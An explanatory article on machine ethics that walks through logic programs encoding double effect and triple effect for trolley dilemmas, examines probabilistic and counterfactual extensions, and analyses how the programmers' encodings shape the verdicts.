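# Testing machine ethics systems by experiment: what implemented models of moral reasoning can and cannot show

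## What are these systems, and what can a test of one be meant to show?

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines whose decisions take account of moral considerations. One branch consists of small programs that take a description of a dilemma and return a moral verdict. Researchers have published such programs since the mid-2000s and have usually tested them by writing a dilemma as facts and rules, adding a moral principle in the same notation, running the program, and comparing its verdict with an expected one. The expected verdict can come from the principle itself, from surveys of ordinary people, or from ethicists, and a match means something different in each case.

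Encoding a moral problem is a large part of the work. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) separates formalising the situation from formalising the moral rule, and treats the first as just as difficult. For example, moral reasoning about a vaccine will change if a significant part of the population is allergic to it, but a program can account for the allergy only if somebody has encoded it.

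In *Computational Modelling of Morality*, a short summary of their research, Pereira and Saptawijaya give two main reasons for building such programs. They say that a running model of moral reasoning could help cognitive scientists find out which principles people apply, and that autonomous machines working on people's behalf, in health care for instance, will need some way to compute moral decisions. A program could serve one of these purposes and be useless for the other.

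### A program of six lines

A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules. Software called a solver derives what follows from them. The programmer describes the problem and leaves the search for solutions to the solver. In *Answer Set Programming*, Brewka, Eiter and Truszczynski (2016) call this style declarative.

Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes an injured stranger on the way. If she stops to help, she will be late.

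```
promised.
injured.
late   <- stop.
helped <- stop, injured.
broken <- promised, late, not released.
falsum <- broken.
```

The top two lines are facts, which state that she made a promise and that the stranger is injured. Three rules follow. The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and", so the line for `late` means that she will be late if she stops. The line that begins with `falsum`, the sign for a contradiction, is an integrity constraint, a rule that discards every outcome in which a forbidden combination holds. Here it discards any outcome with a broken promise.

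The expression `not released` uses default negation, which means it holds whenever the solver cannot derive `released`. If nothing in the program shows that the friend has let her off, the solver treats her as not released.

The programmer declares her possible actions, `stop` and `walk_on`, as abducibles rather than facts. Abducibles are statements that the solver may assume in order to explore their consequences, and here it may assume exactly one at a time. The programmer also specifies that, among the outcomes that pass the constraint, those with `helped` are preferred to those without it.

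When the solver assumes `stop`, it derives `late`, `helped` and, since nothing yields `released`, also `broken`. When it assumes `walk_on`, it derives nothing beyond the two facts. Without the constraint, each of these outcomes is a stable model, a set of conclusions that the program supports when anything not derivable counts as false. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz introduced the idea in 1988, and you can carry out their test by hand. You guess a set of statements, remove every rule that has a condition `not x` where `x` is in the guess, and delete all other `not` conditions as satisfied. You then derive whatever follows from the remaining program. The guess is stable if this derivation gives exactly the same set. If the guess contains both `stop` and `released`, the rule for `broken` is removed, but no fact or rule yields `released`, so the guess fails.

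The constraint then discards the model with `stop`, because that model also contains `broken`. The one remaining model's verdict is to walk on. The preference for helping makes no difference, since it only ranks models that satisfy the constraint.

If we then add the fact `released`, because the friend has sent a message that there is no hurry, the solver can no longer derive `broken`. Both models now pass the constraint, the preference selects the one with `helped`, and the verdict changes to stopping. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because adding a fact can remove an earlier conclusion, which cannot happen in classical logic.

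### Why researchers chose this tool

Moral rules tend to have exceptions. For this reason, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi think non-monotonic logics suit machine ethics, as they explain in their 2020 review of the field, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*. In the lunch program, the exception takes two words. A programmer can add a further exception for emergencies with the rule `released <- emergency`, without changing any other line. Pereira and Saptawijaya choose logic programming on similar grounds in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2009), which presents their programs for the trolley problem. Default negation expresses exceptions, abducibles and stable models generate the possible decisions and their consequences, and preferences select among the decisions.

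People can also read the rules. Dyoub and colleagues point out that ethicists have long stated their theories in declarative form. A philosopher with an hour's training could compare the six lines above with the principle behind them. Users can also trace the verdict, which is to walk on because stopping leads to `broken`, which follows from `promised`, `late` and the absence of `released`. Dyoub and colleagues contrast this with statistical machine learning, where the user often cannot see how the model reached its output.

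These advantages hold for a six-line program, but several hundred rules, with exceptions to the exceptions, are much harder to read. A trace also ends at the facts and rules that the programmer supplied. It shows that the program derives `late` from `stop` because a line of the program links them, but it can't show whether a two-minute stop would really have made the woman late.

### Double effect and two trolley cases

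The trolley programs of Pereira and Saptawijaya implement the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a foreseen side effect of a greater good but forbids it as the intended means to that good. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a fuller version by Joseph Mangan, from 1949, with four conditions:

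- The act in itself is good, or at least indifferent.
- The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
- The bad effect is not what produces the good effect.
- There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

All four conditions have to hold. A doctor who gave a lethal dose of painkiller for kidney stones could not defend herself by saying she foresaw the death but did not intend it, because relieving the pain of kidney stones is not a grave enough reason.

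The trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, supplies the standard test cases. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. In the bystander case, Hank is standing next to a switch that would turn the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person. In the footbridge case, Ian is standing on a bridge over the track beside a heavy man. If Ian pushes the man off, his body will stop the trolley and he will die. In both cases, acting would kill one person and save five. Pereira and Saptawijaya cite studies by Marc Hauser and John Mikhail in which most people nevertheless judged it permissible to throw the switch but impermissible to push the man.

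Double effect gives the same pair of verdicts. Hank's rescue would work just as well if the side track were empty, so the death is a side effect. Ian's rescue depends on the man, because the trolley would not stop without a body on the track.

### Rules written by hand and rules learned from examples

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote their rules by hand, whereas inductive logic programming (ILP) learns if-then rules from examples that someone has labelled right or wrong. The programmer supplies background knowledge *B*, positive examples *E*⁺ and negative examples *E*⁻, and the algorithm searches for a set of rules *H* that, together with *B*, entails all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. GenEth, by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, learns its principles this way.

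*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) describes a small example in which an algorithm learns ethical rules for a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot first recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight, with no evidence for the claim, and the trainer labels the answer unethical. From this case the algorithm forms a rule that is too broad, classing every answer as unethical. The trainer then labels an answer that has supporting evidence "not unethical", and the algorithm narrows the rule to answers without such evidence. After two more cases, it adds a separate rule against answers that spread a false belief.

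In one of those two cases, the answer exploited the customer's emotions but spread no false belief, and it was labelled "not unethical". After four cases, the learned rules therefore allowed emotional exploitation on its own, although Dyoub and colleagues themselves call it unethical to stir up fear or sadness to manipulate customers. With learning, people make the moral judgement when they label the cases rather than when they write the rules. The programmer also still chooses which conditions the rules can use. Here they were lack of evidence, false belief and exploited emotion, and the algorithm could not have found a rule about anything else.

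### Four claims

A researcher who reports that a program "gave the right answer" in the bystander case may mean any of four things. The *implementation claim* is that the program correctly carries out its stated moral principle. The *descriptive claim* is that its verdicts, or its way of reaching them, match people's. The *normative claim* is that its verdicts are morally right. The *behavioural claim* is that a machine using the program would act well in the world.

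The lunch program shows how different these claims are. Its principle is never to break a promise from which you have not been released and, among the remaining choices, to help an injured person if you can. Checking whether the program follows this principle requires only the program and the principle, and this program is small enough to test completely. Each of `promised`, `injured` and `released` is either present or absent, which makes eight situations. In the two with a promise and no release, the verdict is to walk on. Of the other six, three have an injury, and the verdict is to stop; in the three without one, either choice is allowed. All eight results agree with the principle, so the implementation claim holds, and no survey could strengthen or weaken it. Larger programs have too many combinations to test them all, so without a general proof, a few successful cases leave the claim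 open for the rest.

Yet in the original situation, the program has a woman walk past an injured stranger for the sake of lunch. To support the descriptive claim, researchers would have to ask people what she should do, and they would almost certainly say she should help the stranger.

Even if the program had matched people's verdicts, that would not have shown that they reason as it does. A one-line program that returns `stop` whenever somebody is injured would agree with nearly everyone about this case, and it contains nothing about promises. To show that people reason as a program does, a researcher needs evidence about their reasoning as well as their verdicts. This matters particularly for double effect. *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) examines the proposal that something like the doctrine is a fundamental but unconscious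 part of human moral psychology. If it is unconscious, people cannot confirm it when asked, and Pereira and Saptawijaya note that participants in the trolley studies could not explain the rules behind their judgements.

The normative claim needs moral argument. In the lunch case, the stranger's injury matters more than the friend's wait, so a principle that forbids stopping is bad, however faithfully a programmer has implemented it. The trolley cases are harder, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a three-way dispute about them. Mikhail takes the usual pair of verdicts as proof of an implicit principle that separates intended means from side effects. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who had earlier defended throwing the switch, argued in 2008 that a bystander should not do it. Alison McIntyre denies that double effect could explain why throwing the switch is permissible. If Thomson's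 later view is correct, a program that returns "permissible" for the bystander case is wrong, even though it agrees with most people.

A robot that ran the lunch program would fail in its behaviour by leaving an injured person on the pavement. Even if its designers accepted the principle it was given, the robot could still fail to follow it. If the friend's message arrived while the robot's connection was down, `released` would never enter the program. Default negation would then yield `not released`, and the robot would walk on when its own principle required it to stop, even though the solver had worked correctly. Only trials of the whole machine, including its sensors, could show how often such failures happen.

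A program can also fail the implementation claim but appear to satisfy the others. Suppose the programmer forgets the last line of the listing. Then nothing discards the model with `stop`, so the preference selects it and the program recommends helping the stranger. Most people would approve, and a moral philosopher probably would too, but the program no longer carries out its principle. Anyone who checked it only against popular opinion would miss the error.

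Published work often makes several of these claims at once. Pereira and Saptawijaya make an implementation claim when they report that their programs deliver the decisions that follow from double effect, and a descriptive claim when they add that these decisions conform to experiments on people. They express only a hope about behaviour, which is that the research will help to give autonomous agents morals. The implementation and descriptive results are not independent. Pereira and Saptawijaya chose double effect because earlier studies had found people's trolley judgements consistent with it, so a program that applied the principle correctly to the same cases was almost certain to match those judgements.

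## How does a logic program reach a verdict on the trolley problem?

Pereira and Saptawijaya ran their trolley programs in ACORDA, a system for what they call prospective logic programming, in which a program works out the consequences of every available action before selecting one. ACORDA runs on XSB Prolog, a logic programming language, and uses a solver called Smodels to search for stable models.

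Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a separate program for each dilemma and expressed double effect in a few further lines. Each program follows the same steps as the lunch program, from assuming each action to ranking the models that pass the constraints. They define an appropriate decision as one that conforms to what most people decide, in adherence to double effect. This definition relies on popular judgement and leaves out moral argument about who is right.

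### Six cases and their expected verdicts

In all six cases, a runaway trolley threatens five people on the track, and somebody nearby can save them by an act that kills one man. Pereira and Saptawijaya took the cases and the majority verdicts from John Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007), which models moral knowledge on Chomsky's account of grammar.

| Case | Available act | Effect on the trolley | Expected verdict |
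|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Throw a switch | It turns onto a side track and kills a man there | Permissible |
| Footbridge | Push a heavy man off a bridge | His body stops it | Impermissible |
| Loop Track | Throw a switch | It turns onto a loop, where a heavy man's body slows it | Impermissible |
| Man-in-front | Throw a switch | It turns onto a side track, where a heavy object slows it and a man in front of the object dies | Permissible |
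| Drop Man | Throw a switch that drops a heavy man from a bridge | His body stops it | Impermissible |
| Collapse Bridge | Throw a switch that collapses a bridge with a man on it | The fallen bridge stops it | Permissible |

The number of deaths is the same in every case, so counting them cannot separate the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. The kind of act doesn't either, since five of the six cases involve a switch and people reject two of those. In the three impermissible cases, the man's body stops or slows the trolley. A program that reproduces all six verdicts needs a way to represent that fact.

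### The bystander case, rule by rule

Slightly shortened and with one name changed, the main lines of the Bystander program are:

```
human(john).
on_side(john).
side_track.

expect(watching).
end(die(5)) <- consider(watching).

expect(throwing_switch) <- side_track.
trolley_turns <- consider(throwing_switch).
kill(1) <- trolley_turns, on_side(X), human(X).
end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- kill(N), trolley_turns.
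```

The facts at the top put a man called John on the side track. The capital letters `X` and `N` are variables, which the solver fills in. `expect` marks an action as an available abducible, and `consider` holds when the solver assumes that action. ACORDA allows the assumption only if `expect` holds for the action and the program contains no expectation to the contrary. Another declaration makes the two actions mutually exclusive.

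If the solver assumes `watching`, it derives the ending `end(die(5))`, in which five people die. If it assumes `throwing_switch`, it derives `trolley_turns`. Because John is human and on the side track, it then derives `kill(1)` and the ending `end(save_men,ni_kill(1))`, in which the five live and one man dies. The label `ni_kill` means an unintended killing, and other programs in the set use `i_kill` for an intended one. Here the programmers wrote `ni_kill` into the last rule themselves, so the solver does not have to work out whether the death was intended.

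Double effect enters through these lines:

```
observed_end <- end(X).
observed_end <- end(X,Y).
falsum <- not observed_end.
falsum <- intentional_killing.
intentional_killing <- end(save_men,i_kill(Y)).
```

The constraint on `observed_end` discards any model without an ending, so the solver must follow every possible decision through to its result. The constraint on `intentional_killing` discards any model whose ending is labelled `i_kill`. Neither Bystander model has that label, so both remain.

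The preference rule then compares the number of deaths. *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA*, by Pereira and Saptawijaya, gives the rule in two clauses. The first eliminates the model in which the agent watches if watching leads to more deaths than acting. The second eliminates the model in which the agent acts if watching leads to the same number of deaths or fewer, so watching is preferred when the numbers are equal. In Bystander, watching leads to five deaths and acting to one, so only `throwing_switch` remains.

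This final answer goes slightly further than the survey question, which was whether throwing the switch is *permissible*. The constraints leave both actions available, and the preference for fewer deaths then rules out watching, leaving throwing the switch as the only acceptable decision. Double effect allows Hank to throw the switch but does not oblige him to, so the obligation comes from the preference. Part of that preference does belong to double effect, because killing six to save five would serve no greater good, and the second clause rules it out.

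In *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira (2015) later described the constraint stage as capturing deontological judgement, which forbids certain acts whatever they achieve, and the preference stage as capturing utilitarian judgement, which favours the best total outcome.

### Why the footbridge comes out differently

In the Footbridge program, the facts say that John is human, heavy and standing near Ian. The option of watching works as before. With some names changed, these rules describe the other option:

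```
expect(shove(X)) <- stand_near(X).
lands_on_track(X) <- consider(shove(X)).
stops_trolley(X) <- heavy(X), lands_on_track(X).
kill(1) <- lands_on_track(X), human(X).
kill(0) <- lands_on_track(X), inanimate_object(X).
end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <-
    stops_trolley(X), human(X), kill(N).
end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <-
    stops_trolley(X), inanimate_object(X), kill(N).
```

When the solver assumes `shove(john)`, it derives that John is on the track, that he stops the train and that one person dies. Because a human stops the train, the ending is `end(save_men,i_kill(1))`. The solver then derives `intentional_killing`, and the constraint discards the model. The only decision left is to watch, so five people die.

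The constraint removes the alternative before the preference can be used to compare five deaths with one. The verdict would therefore be the same if there were five thousand people on the track.

Drop Man and Collapse Bridge use the same pair of ending rules. In Drop Man, John is the heavy thing that falls, so the ending gets `i_kill`. In Collapse Bridge, the bridge falls, and the facts list it as inanimate, so the ending gets `ni_kill` even though John still dies. Man-in-front also gets `ni_kill`, since a rock slows the trolley and the man in front of it dies without contributing to the rescue.

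Pereira and Saptawijaya also tried variants with a rock, to see how flexible their version of the principle was. In one Footbridge variant, both John and a heavy rock are within Ian's reach. In another, only one of them is there, and the program leaves open which:

```
stand_near(john) <- not stand_near(rock).
stand_near(rock) <- not stand_near(john).
```

Each rule applies when the other's conclusion is missing, so there are two stable possibilities, one with John and one with the rock. The solver explores both in a single run.

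The either-or variant needed a different preference rule. The usual rule compares every model with every other, even across the two situations. It would eliminate the model in which Ian stands beside John and watches five people die, because no one dies when Ian pushes the rock. But Ian has no rock to push when John is standing there. Pereira and Saptawijaya replaced the rule with one that eliminates a model only if five people die *and* a rock is within reach.

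### The results

For the programs that use double effect, the published results table amounts to the following.

| Case | Models that pass the constraints | Models left after the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Throw switch; watch | Throw switch |
| Footbridge, man and rock | Watch; push rock | Push rock |
| Footbridge, man or rock | Watch (man there); watch (rock there); push rock | Watch (man there); push rock |
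| Loop Track, man on left loop and rock on right | Switch to right loop; watch | Switch to right loop |
| Loop Track, man or rock | Watch (man there); watch (rock there); throw switch (rock there) | Watch (man there); throw switch (rock there) |
| Man-in-front | Watch; throw switch | Throw switch |
| Drop Man | Watch | Watch |
| Collapse Bridge | Watch; throw switch | Throw switch |

These outcomes agree with all six expected verdicts. Four of the original cases have their own rows in the table. The either-or rows cover the other two, the original Footbridge and Loop Track, through the models in which the man is there.

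Mikhail's verdicts don't cover the rock variants, so these variants add no evidence that the programs match people. They are more useful for checking the implementation, because a program that simply banned pushing would pass the original Footbridge case but fail the rock variants.

A small error in the published code makes it inconsistent with the reported results. In the either-or Loop Track program, the rule for an intended killing yields `end(save(5),i_kill(N))`, but the definition of intentional killing covers only `end(save_men,i_kill(Y))`. A solver treats `save(5)` and `save_men` as unrelated terms, so if you ran the two listings together as printed, the constraint would not remove the model in which the trolley hits the man. In the table, that model is removed, and the action is called `throwing_switch` where the listing has `flipping_switch`. Pereira and Saptawijaya presumably ran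 a corrected version, so the table is not evidence about the code as printed.

### Triple effect and the third loop

Philosophers have been less sure than Mikhail's respondents about the loop. Pereira and Saptawijaya cite Otsuka's *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem* (2008) for the observation that turning the trolley onto the loop seems permissible to most moral philosophers. This judgement is hard to reconcile with double effect because the loop leads back to the main track. The five survive only if the trolley hits the man, so his death looks like a means of saving them.

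Frances Kamm proposed the principle of triple effect to deal with such cases. Under this principle, doing something *in order to* bring about a harm remains impermissible, but doing it *because* the harm will occur can be permissible. On Kamm's account, Ned turns the trolley to get it away from the five. Turning it creates a new problem, since the loop would bring it back, and the man's presence removes that problem. Ned therefore acts because the trolley will hit the man, but not in order to make it hit him.

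Pereira and Saptawijaya contrast this with a loop that is empty at the start, where Ned has to throw the switch and then push a man onto the loop. The only purpose of the push is to get the man hit, so the doctrine of triple effect forbids the push.

The third Loop Track program contains both situations, again through a pair of rules that leave open whether a man is already on the loop. Shortened in the same way as the Bystander program, its key lines are:

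```
expect(shoving) <-
    consider(throwing_switch), empty_sidetrack.
end(save_men,standing_hitting) <-
    trolley_turns, man_stand_sidetrack.
end(save_men,placing_hitting) <-
    trolley_turns, consider(shoving).
intentional_killing <- end(save_men,placing_hitting).
```

If the man is already on the loop, throwing the switch leads to `standing_hitting`, which no constraint forbids. If the loop is empty, the trolley can be stopped only if the solver also assumes the action `shoving`. That leads to `placing_hitting`, which counts as intentional killing, so the constraint rules out the model.

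Four models satisfy the constraints, since Ned can watch or throw the switch, and the loop can have the man on it or be empty. Applying the preference leaves two models, one in which the man is already on the loop and Ned throws the switch, and one in which the loop is empty and Ned watches.

ACORDA can also inspect a finished model, checking whether a statement holds in it without assuming anything more. Pereira and Saptawijaya use inspection to give "because" and "in order to" a computational meaning. When the man is already on the loop, inspection alone finds the obstacle that stops the trolley, but when the loop is empty, the solver has to assume a further action that puts an obstacle there.

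The program distinguishes the two situations, but it does not provide a clean comparison of two principles, because Pereira and Saptawijaya changed both the definition of intentional killing and the labels on the endings. The third program never produces `i_kill`, so the double-effect definition would match nothing there, and the solver would allow even the push.

A successful run also cannot show that Kamm's distinction fits the case. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008) argues that even if the distinction can be sustained, it does not seem to apply to the loop, and questions whether it has any normative significance. If the paper is right, the program permits Ned's action on grounds that do not hold in his situation.

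### What Pereira and Saptawijaya conclude

Pereira and Saptawijaya write that their results "comply with the results found for most people" in laboratory experiments on morality. This is accurate for the programs that use double effect, but not for every row of their table. The triple-effect program allows Ned to turn the trolley towards the man, while Mikhail's verdict for that case is "impermissible".

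They call the work a "preliminary attempt" and ultimately want to build a toolkit in which a programmer could write any chosen moral rule. The remaining tasks they list include adding ready-made rules for quick decisions and ways to settle conflicts between moral rules. *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA* adds that the system should learn how its actions turned out, because an action may have side effects that the program did not predict. The trolley programs have no such feedback, so a rule that a heavy man stops a train holds every time it is applied.

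### Adding uncertainty

Later work relaxed that assumption. Pereira and Saptawijaya collected this work in their 2016 book *Programming Machine Ethics*, which uses three systems. According to its chapter *Modeling morality using logic programming*, ACORDA handles the trolley cases, Probabilistic EPA handles uncertain actions, and Qualm handles counterfactual questions and changes in an agent's moral rules. Only Qualm was new (Pereira and Saptawijaya 2016, *Logic programming systems affording morality experiments*).

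The work on uncertainty first appeared in Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira's *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, which returns to the bystander case but no longer assumes that the five people will die if Hank does nothing, because they might help one another off the track. Each person gets help with probability 0.6. Anyone without help dies, and anyone with help still dies with probability 0.4.

The probability that a given person dies is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. The probability that all five die is 0.64⁵, or about 0.107. The program multiplies this by five, gets 0.54, and compares it with the one certain death on the side track. Since 0.54 is less than 1, the verdict is to watch.

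Han and colleagues then raise the risk of death for a person who gets help from 0.4 to 0.6. Each person now dies with probability 0.76, and all five die with probability 0.254. Five times 0.254 is 1.27, which is more than 1, so the verdict changes to throwing the switch. The verdict changes when the probability that all five die passes 1/5.

The arithmetic follows the program's rule, but the rule is a strange measure of the greater good because it counts only the outcome in which everybody dies. In the first setting, the probability that exactly four people die is 0.30, almost three times the probability that all five die, yet the program gives that outcome no weight. The expected number of deaths from watching is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, not 0.54. A program that minimised expected deaths would throw the switch in both settings. Han and colleagues acknowledge a different simplification in their model,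 that extra helpers do not improve a person's chances.

Han and colleagues' revised footbridge case moves further from double effect. Ian can push a man so that the man lands near a switch and, if he survives the fall, throws it. The man may later take revenge on Ian. The program assigns a value to each outcome, −5 for five deaths and −10 for revenge, and chooses the action with the higher expected value, with no constraint against intended killing. It chooses to push in five of the eleven reported settings, although Han and colleagues say that double effect forbids this push and only triple effect allows it.

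In the most extreme settings, the five will certainly die if Ian watches, and the pushed man will certainly survive and save them. Watching scores −5. With a 20 per cent chance of revenge, pushing scores −2, so the program chooses to push. With a 60 per cent chance, pushing scores −6, so the program lets the five die rather than put Ian at risk. Han and colleagues comment that the decision maker's own benefit and safety come first here. The program makes this choice because revenge on Ian scores −10, twice as bad as five deaths.

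A third program models a jury that must judge whether Ian pushed the man intentionally, although nobody saw him do it. If Ian was not in a hurry and the bridge was not slippery, the program puts the probability of an intentional push at 0.97, above the 0.95 threshold for guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If he was running and the bridge was slippery, the probability is 0.05, and the verdict is not guilty. If the jurors know only that the bridge was dry, the probability falls between the thresholds for guilty and not guilty, and the program gives no verdict.

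Han and colleagues chose these probabilities for illustration and did not estimate them from real cases. They call the work a "proof of principle" and say it is not a proposal for building ethics into machines.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya use counterfactuals to tell a means from a side effect, instead of labelling endings as intended or unintended killings as they had before. They ask whether the goal would have failed if the harm had not occurred. If so, the harm was a means to the goal, and double effect forbids the act. If the goal would have succeeded anyway, the harm was a side effect.

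The procedure adapts one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The program first finds the assumptions that explain what happened. It then blocks the rules that produced the harm, leaving the rest of the program as it was. Finally, it checks whether the goal still follows.

Two wartime bombings show how this works. A terror bomber attacks civilians to frighten the enemy into ending the war, whereas a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians nearby will die. With the paper's abbreviations spelled out, the terror-bombing program is:

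```
war_ends <- enemy_terrorised.
enemy_terrorised <- civilians_killed.
civilians_killed <- civilian_target_bombed.
civilian_target_bombed <- terror_bombing.
```

The tactical-bombing program is:

```
war_ends <- military_target_bombed.
military_target_bombed <- tactical_bombing.
civilians_killed <- tactical_bombing.
```

If you block `civilians_killed` in the terror-bombing program, nothing terrorises the enemy and `war_ends` no longer follows. The deaths were a means, so the act is impermissible. In the tactical-bombing program, `war_ends` still follows from destroying the military target, so the deaths were a side effect and the act is permissible.

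The method also gives a fairer comparison of double and triple effect than the 2009 programs did, because it can apply both principles to the same description of the loop. Under double effect, turning the trolley is impermissible because the five would have died if it had not hit the man. Under triple effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya also ask whether the man would have escaped being hit if nobody had pushed him. He would not have, because he was already on the loop, so turning the trolley is permissible. When the loop starts out empty and somebody pushes him onto it, both principles forbid the act.

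By this time Pereira and Saptawijaya also cite a survey in which 56 per cent of respondents allowed diverting the trolley onto the loop. In 2009 the two researchers had used a majority verdict against the diversion.

The counterfactual test also has a weakness, because it detects whether a harm was necessary for the goal, and an agent can intend a harm that turns out to be unnecessary. In an example from the same paper, lightning and a barbecue can each start a forest fire. If both are present, it is false that there would have been no fire without the lightning. Similarly, suppose a naval blockade would have ended the war at the same time as the terror bombing. The war would still have ended without the civilian deaths, so the test would class those deaths as a side effect and permit the bombing, even though the bomber's plan is the same as before.

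Qualm also lets a programmer switch moral rules on and off during a run. Saptawijaya and Pereira demonstrate this with a story about a robot that must fight one of two guards, a giant spider or a human ninja, to rescue a princess from a castle. The robot's estimated chance of survival is 0.4 against the spider and 0.7 against the ninja. Under a rule requiring a chance above 0.6, it chooses the ninja. The princess then forbids it to kill a human, which leaves no acceptable plan. When she adds a "knight" rule, under which the robot must save her whatever the risk, it fights the spider and does not survive.

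## How much of the verdict did the programmer write in?

Pereira and Saptawijaya knew the six majority verdicts before they wrote their trolley programs, and they wrote a separate program for each case. The programs may have matched the verdicts because they apply double effect correctly, or because the descriptions of the cases suited the expected answers. The listings are short enough to check by hand.

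### Tailorability

Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, call this worry tailorability. They mean the possibility that someone chose a representation to make a particular example work, instead of following a uniform convention with its own justification. Their paper presents MoralDM, a program that models how people decide moral dilemmas.

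A programmer can tailor an encoding to the expected verdict without being dishonest. Every encoding leaves out most of the story, and the programmer keeps the details that seem to matter. A programmer who already knows that people accept one act and reject another will have a good idea which details those are.

To reduce the programmer's influence on the verdict, Dehghani and colleagues use software to translate the dilemmas into logic semi-automatically. The software takes much of its vocabulary from ResearchCyc, a large general-purpose knowledge base. Several other projects use the same translator, and neither it nor ResearchCyc was made to fit a particular moral dilemma.

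A person still has to rewrite each dilemma in simplified English first. In one dilemma, a food convoy is on its way to a refugee camp during a famine. You can order it to a second camp instead, which would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp "will die as a result". In the simplified version, the order "will cause 100 people to die". Some readers of the original might say that the famine kills the 100 and the order only fails to save them. The new wording rules out that reading, which may affect the verdict, because MoralDM treats causing a death as something people refuse to trade against other benefits. The program that translates the English into logic leaves less room to tailor the input to a desired verdict, but whoever simplifies the English can still do so to some extent.

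### Which killings count as intended

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote their logic directly. The checks below are derivations from the rules they printed, not experiments that they reported.

Every case except Bystander uses the same pair of ending rules, which count a killing as intended only if a human stops or slows the trolley. The programs record deaths only as a number, as in `kill(1)`, so the rules don't require that the person who stops the trolley is the one who dies.

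This pair of rules does not work for Bystander, where the trolley runs down another track and nothing stops it. Neither rule would produce an ending, so the constraint against models without an ending would discard the option of throwing the switch, and the program would reject an act that most people permit. The programmers therefore gave Bystander its own clause and wrote the label for an unintended killing into it themselves. The triple-effect program has its own endings and its own definition of intentional killing.

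Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, object that this program is "told" whether an outcome fits the ethical rules. They also point out that the rule's conditions, that a human stops the train and that someone dies, do not indicate whether the killing was intentional.

The objection is correct for Bystander and for the triple-effect program. It is a little too strong for the other five cases, where the solver derives the label from facts about the objects, so the programmers did not write in each verdict separately. But they did write the rule that turns "a human stopped the trolley" into "somebody intended to kill", and that rule would not work for cases about a bombing or a hospital.

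### A heavy man in front of a rock

In the Man-in-front program, the man standing in front of the rock is called Jack. With names changed as before, the main facts and rules are:

```
on_side(rock).
inanimate_object(rock).
heavy(rock).
in_front_of(rock,jack).
human(jack).

kill(1) <- trolley_turns, on_side(X),
    in_front_of(X,Y), human(Y).
slows_trolley(X) <- trolley_turns, on_side(X), heavy(X).
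```

When Oscar, the man at the switch, throws it, only the rock slows the trolley, so the program permits the act.

If we add the facts `on_side(jack)` and `heavy(jack)`, the last rule applies to Jack as well as to the rock, so the solver derives `slows_trolley(jack)`. Because Jack is human, it also derives an intended killing. The constraint rules out that model, so the only decision left is to watch, and five people die.

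The first fact is in the original story, which describes the man as standing on the side track. The program gives his position only in relation to the rock. The story doesn't mention Jack's weight, so the second fact is an addition, though a small one. Adding either fact alone would not change the verdict.

The new verdict is hard to defend under double effect. Oscar has the same plan as before, and the rock would slow the trolley even if Jack were not there. Under the counterfactual test that Pereira and Saptawijaya later adopted, Jack's death would count as a side effect. The 2009 program gets the standard case right partly because it omits a true statement about where Jack is standing.

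### A preference that changes with the story

Pereira and Saptawijaya also had to adjust the preference for fewer deaths. In the either-or Footbridge variant, the general rule would have deleted the model in which Ian watches beside John, and they wanted to keep that model. Their replacement rule relies on the fact `stand_near(rock)`.

This replacement works for only one story. The program for the matching Loop Track variant uses `side_track(rock)` and has no `stand_near` facts, so the replacement would delete nothing there. Correcting the mismatched ending names in that listing would make the general rule cause the same trouble as before. In the triple-effect program, neither printed rule deletes any model, because no ending is labelled `ni_kill`. Yet the results table drops two of that program's four models, including one in which Ned sends the trolley round an empty loop and five people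 die, as they do if he watches. The reported results must therefore depend on some further preference that the paper does not print.

A more general fix would be to compare two models only when they describe the same situation and differ in what the agent does. Watching beside John would then not be ruled out, because the constraint has already removed the only alternative. The programmer would not have to know which object in the story was the harmless one.

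### A rival rule with the same six verdicts

Suppose someone replaced double effect with an absurd principle that forbids killing anyone listed as heavy in the program's facts, but kept the preference for fewer deaths. The table shows how this principle does on the six cases.

| Case | Who dies if the agent acts | Declared heavy? | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | John | No | Permissible |
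| Footbridge | John | Yes | Impermissible |
| Loop Track | John | Yes | Impermissible |
| Man-in-front | Jack | No | Permissible |
| Drop Man | John | Yes | Impermissible |
| Collapse Bridge | John | No | Permissible |

The absurd rule gets all six right. It also gets the rock variants right, since pushing a rock kills nobody.

The coincidence comes from the stories as well as the code. A man has to be heavy for his body to stop a trolley, so the stories include his weight when he is the means of rescue and omit it when his death is a side effect.

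Adding `heavy(john)` to Bystander, which puts a heavy man on the side track, would separate the two principles. Double effect still permits throwing the switch, because the trolley only has to leave the main track, and the Bystander program gives the same verdict. The absurd rule forbids throwing the switch. Pereira and Saptawijaya did not include such a case, so their six matches cannot show that double effect, rather than the men's weight, explains the pattern.

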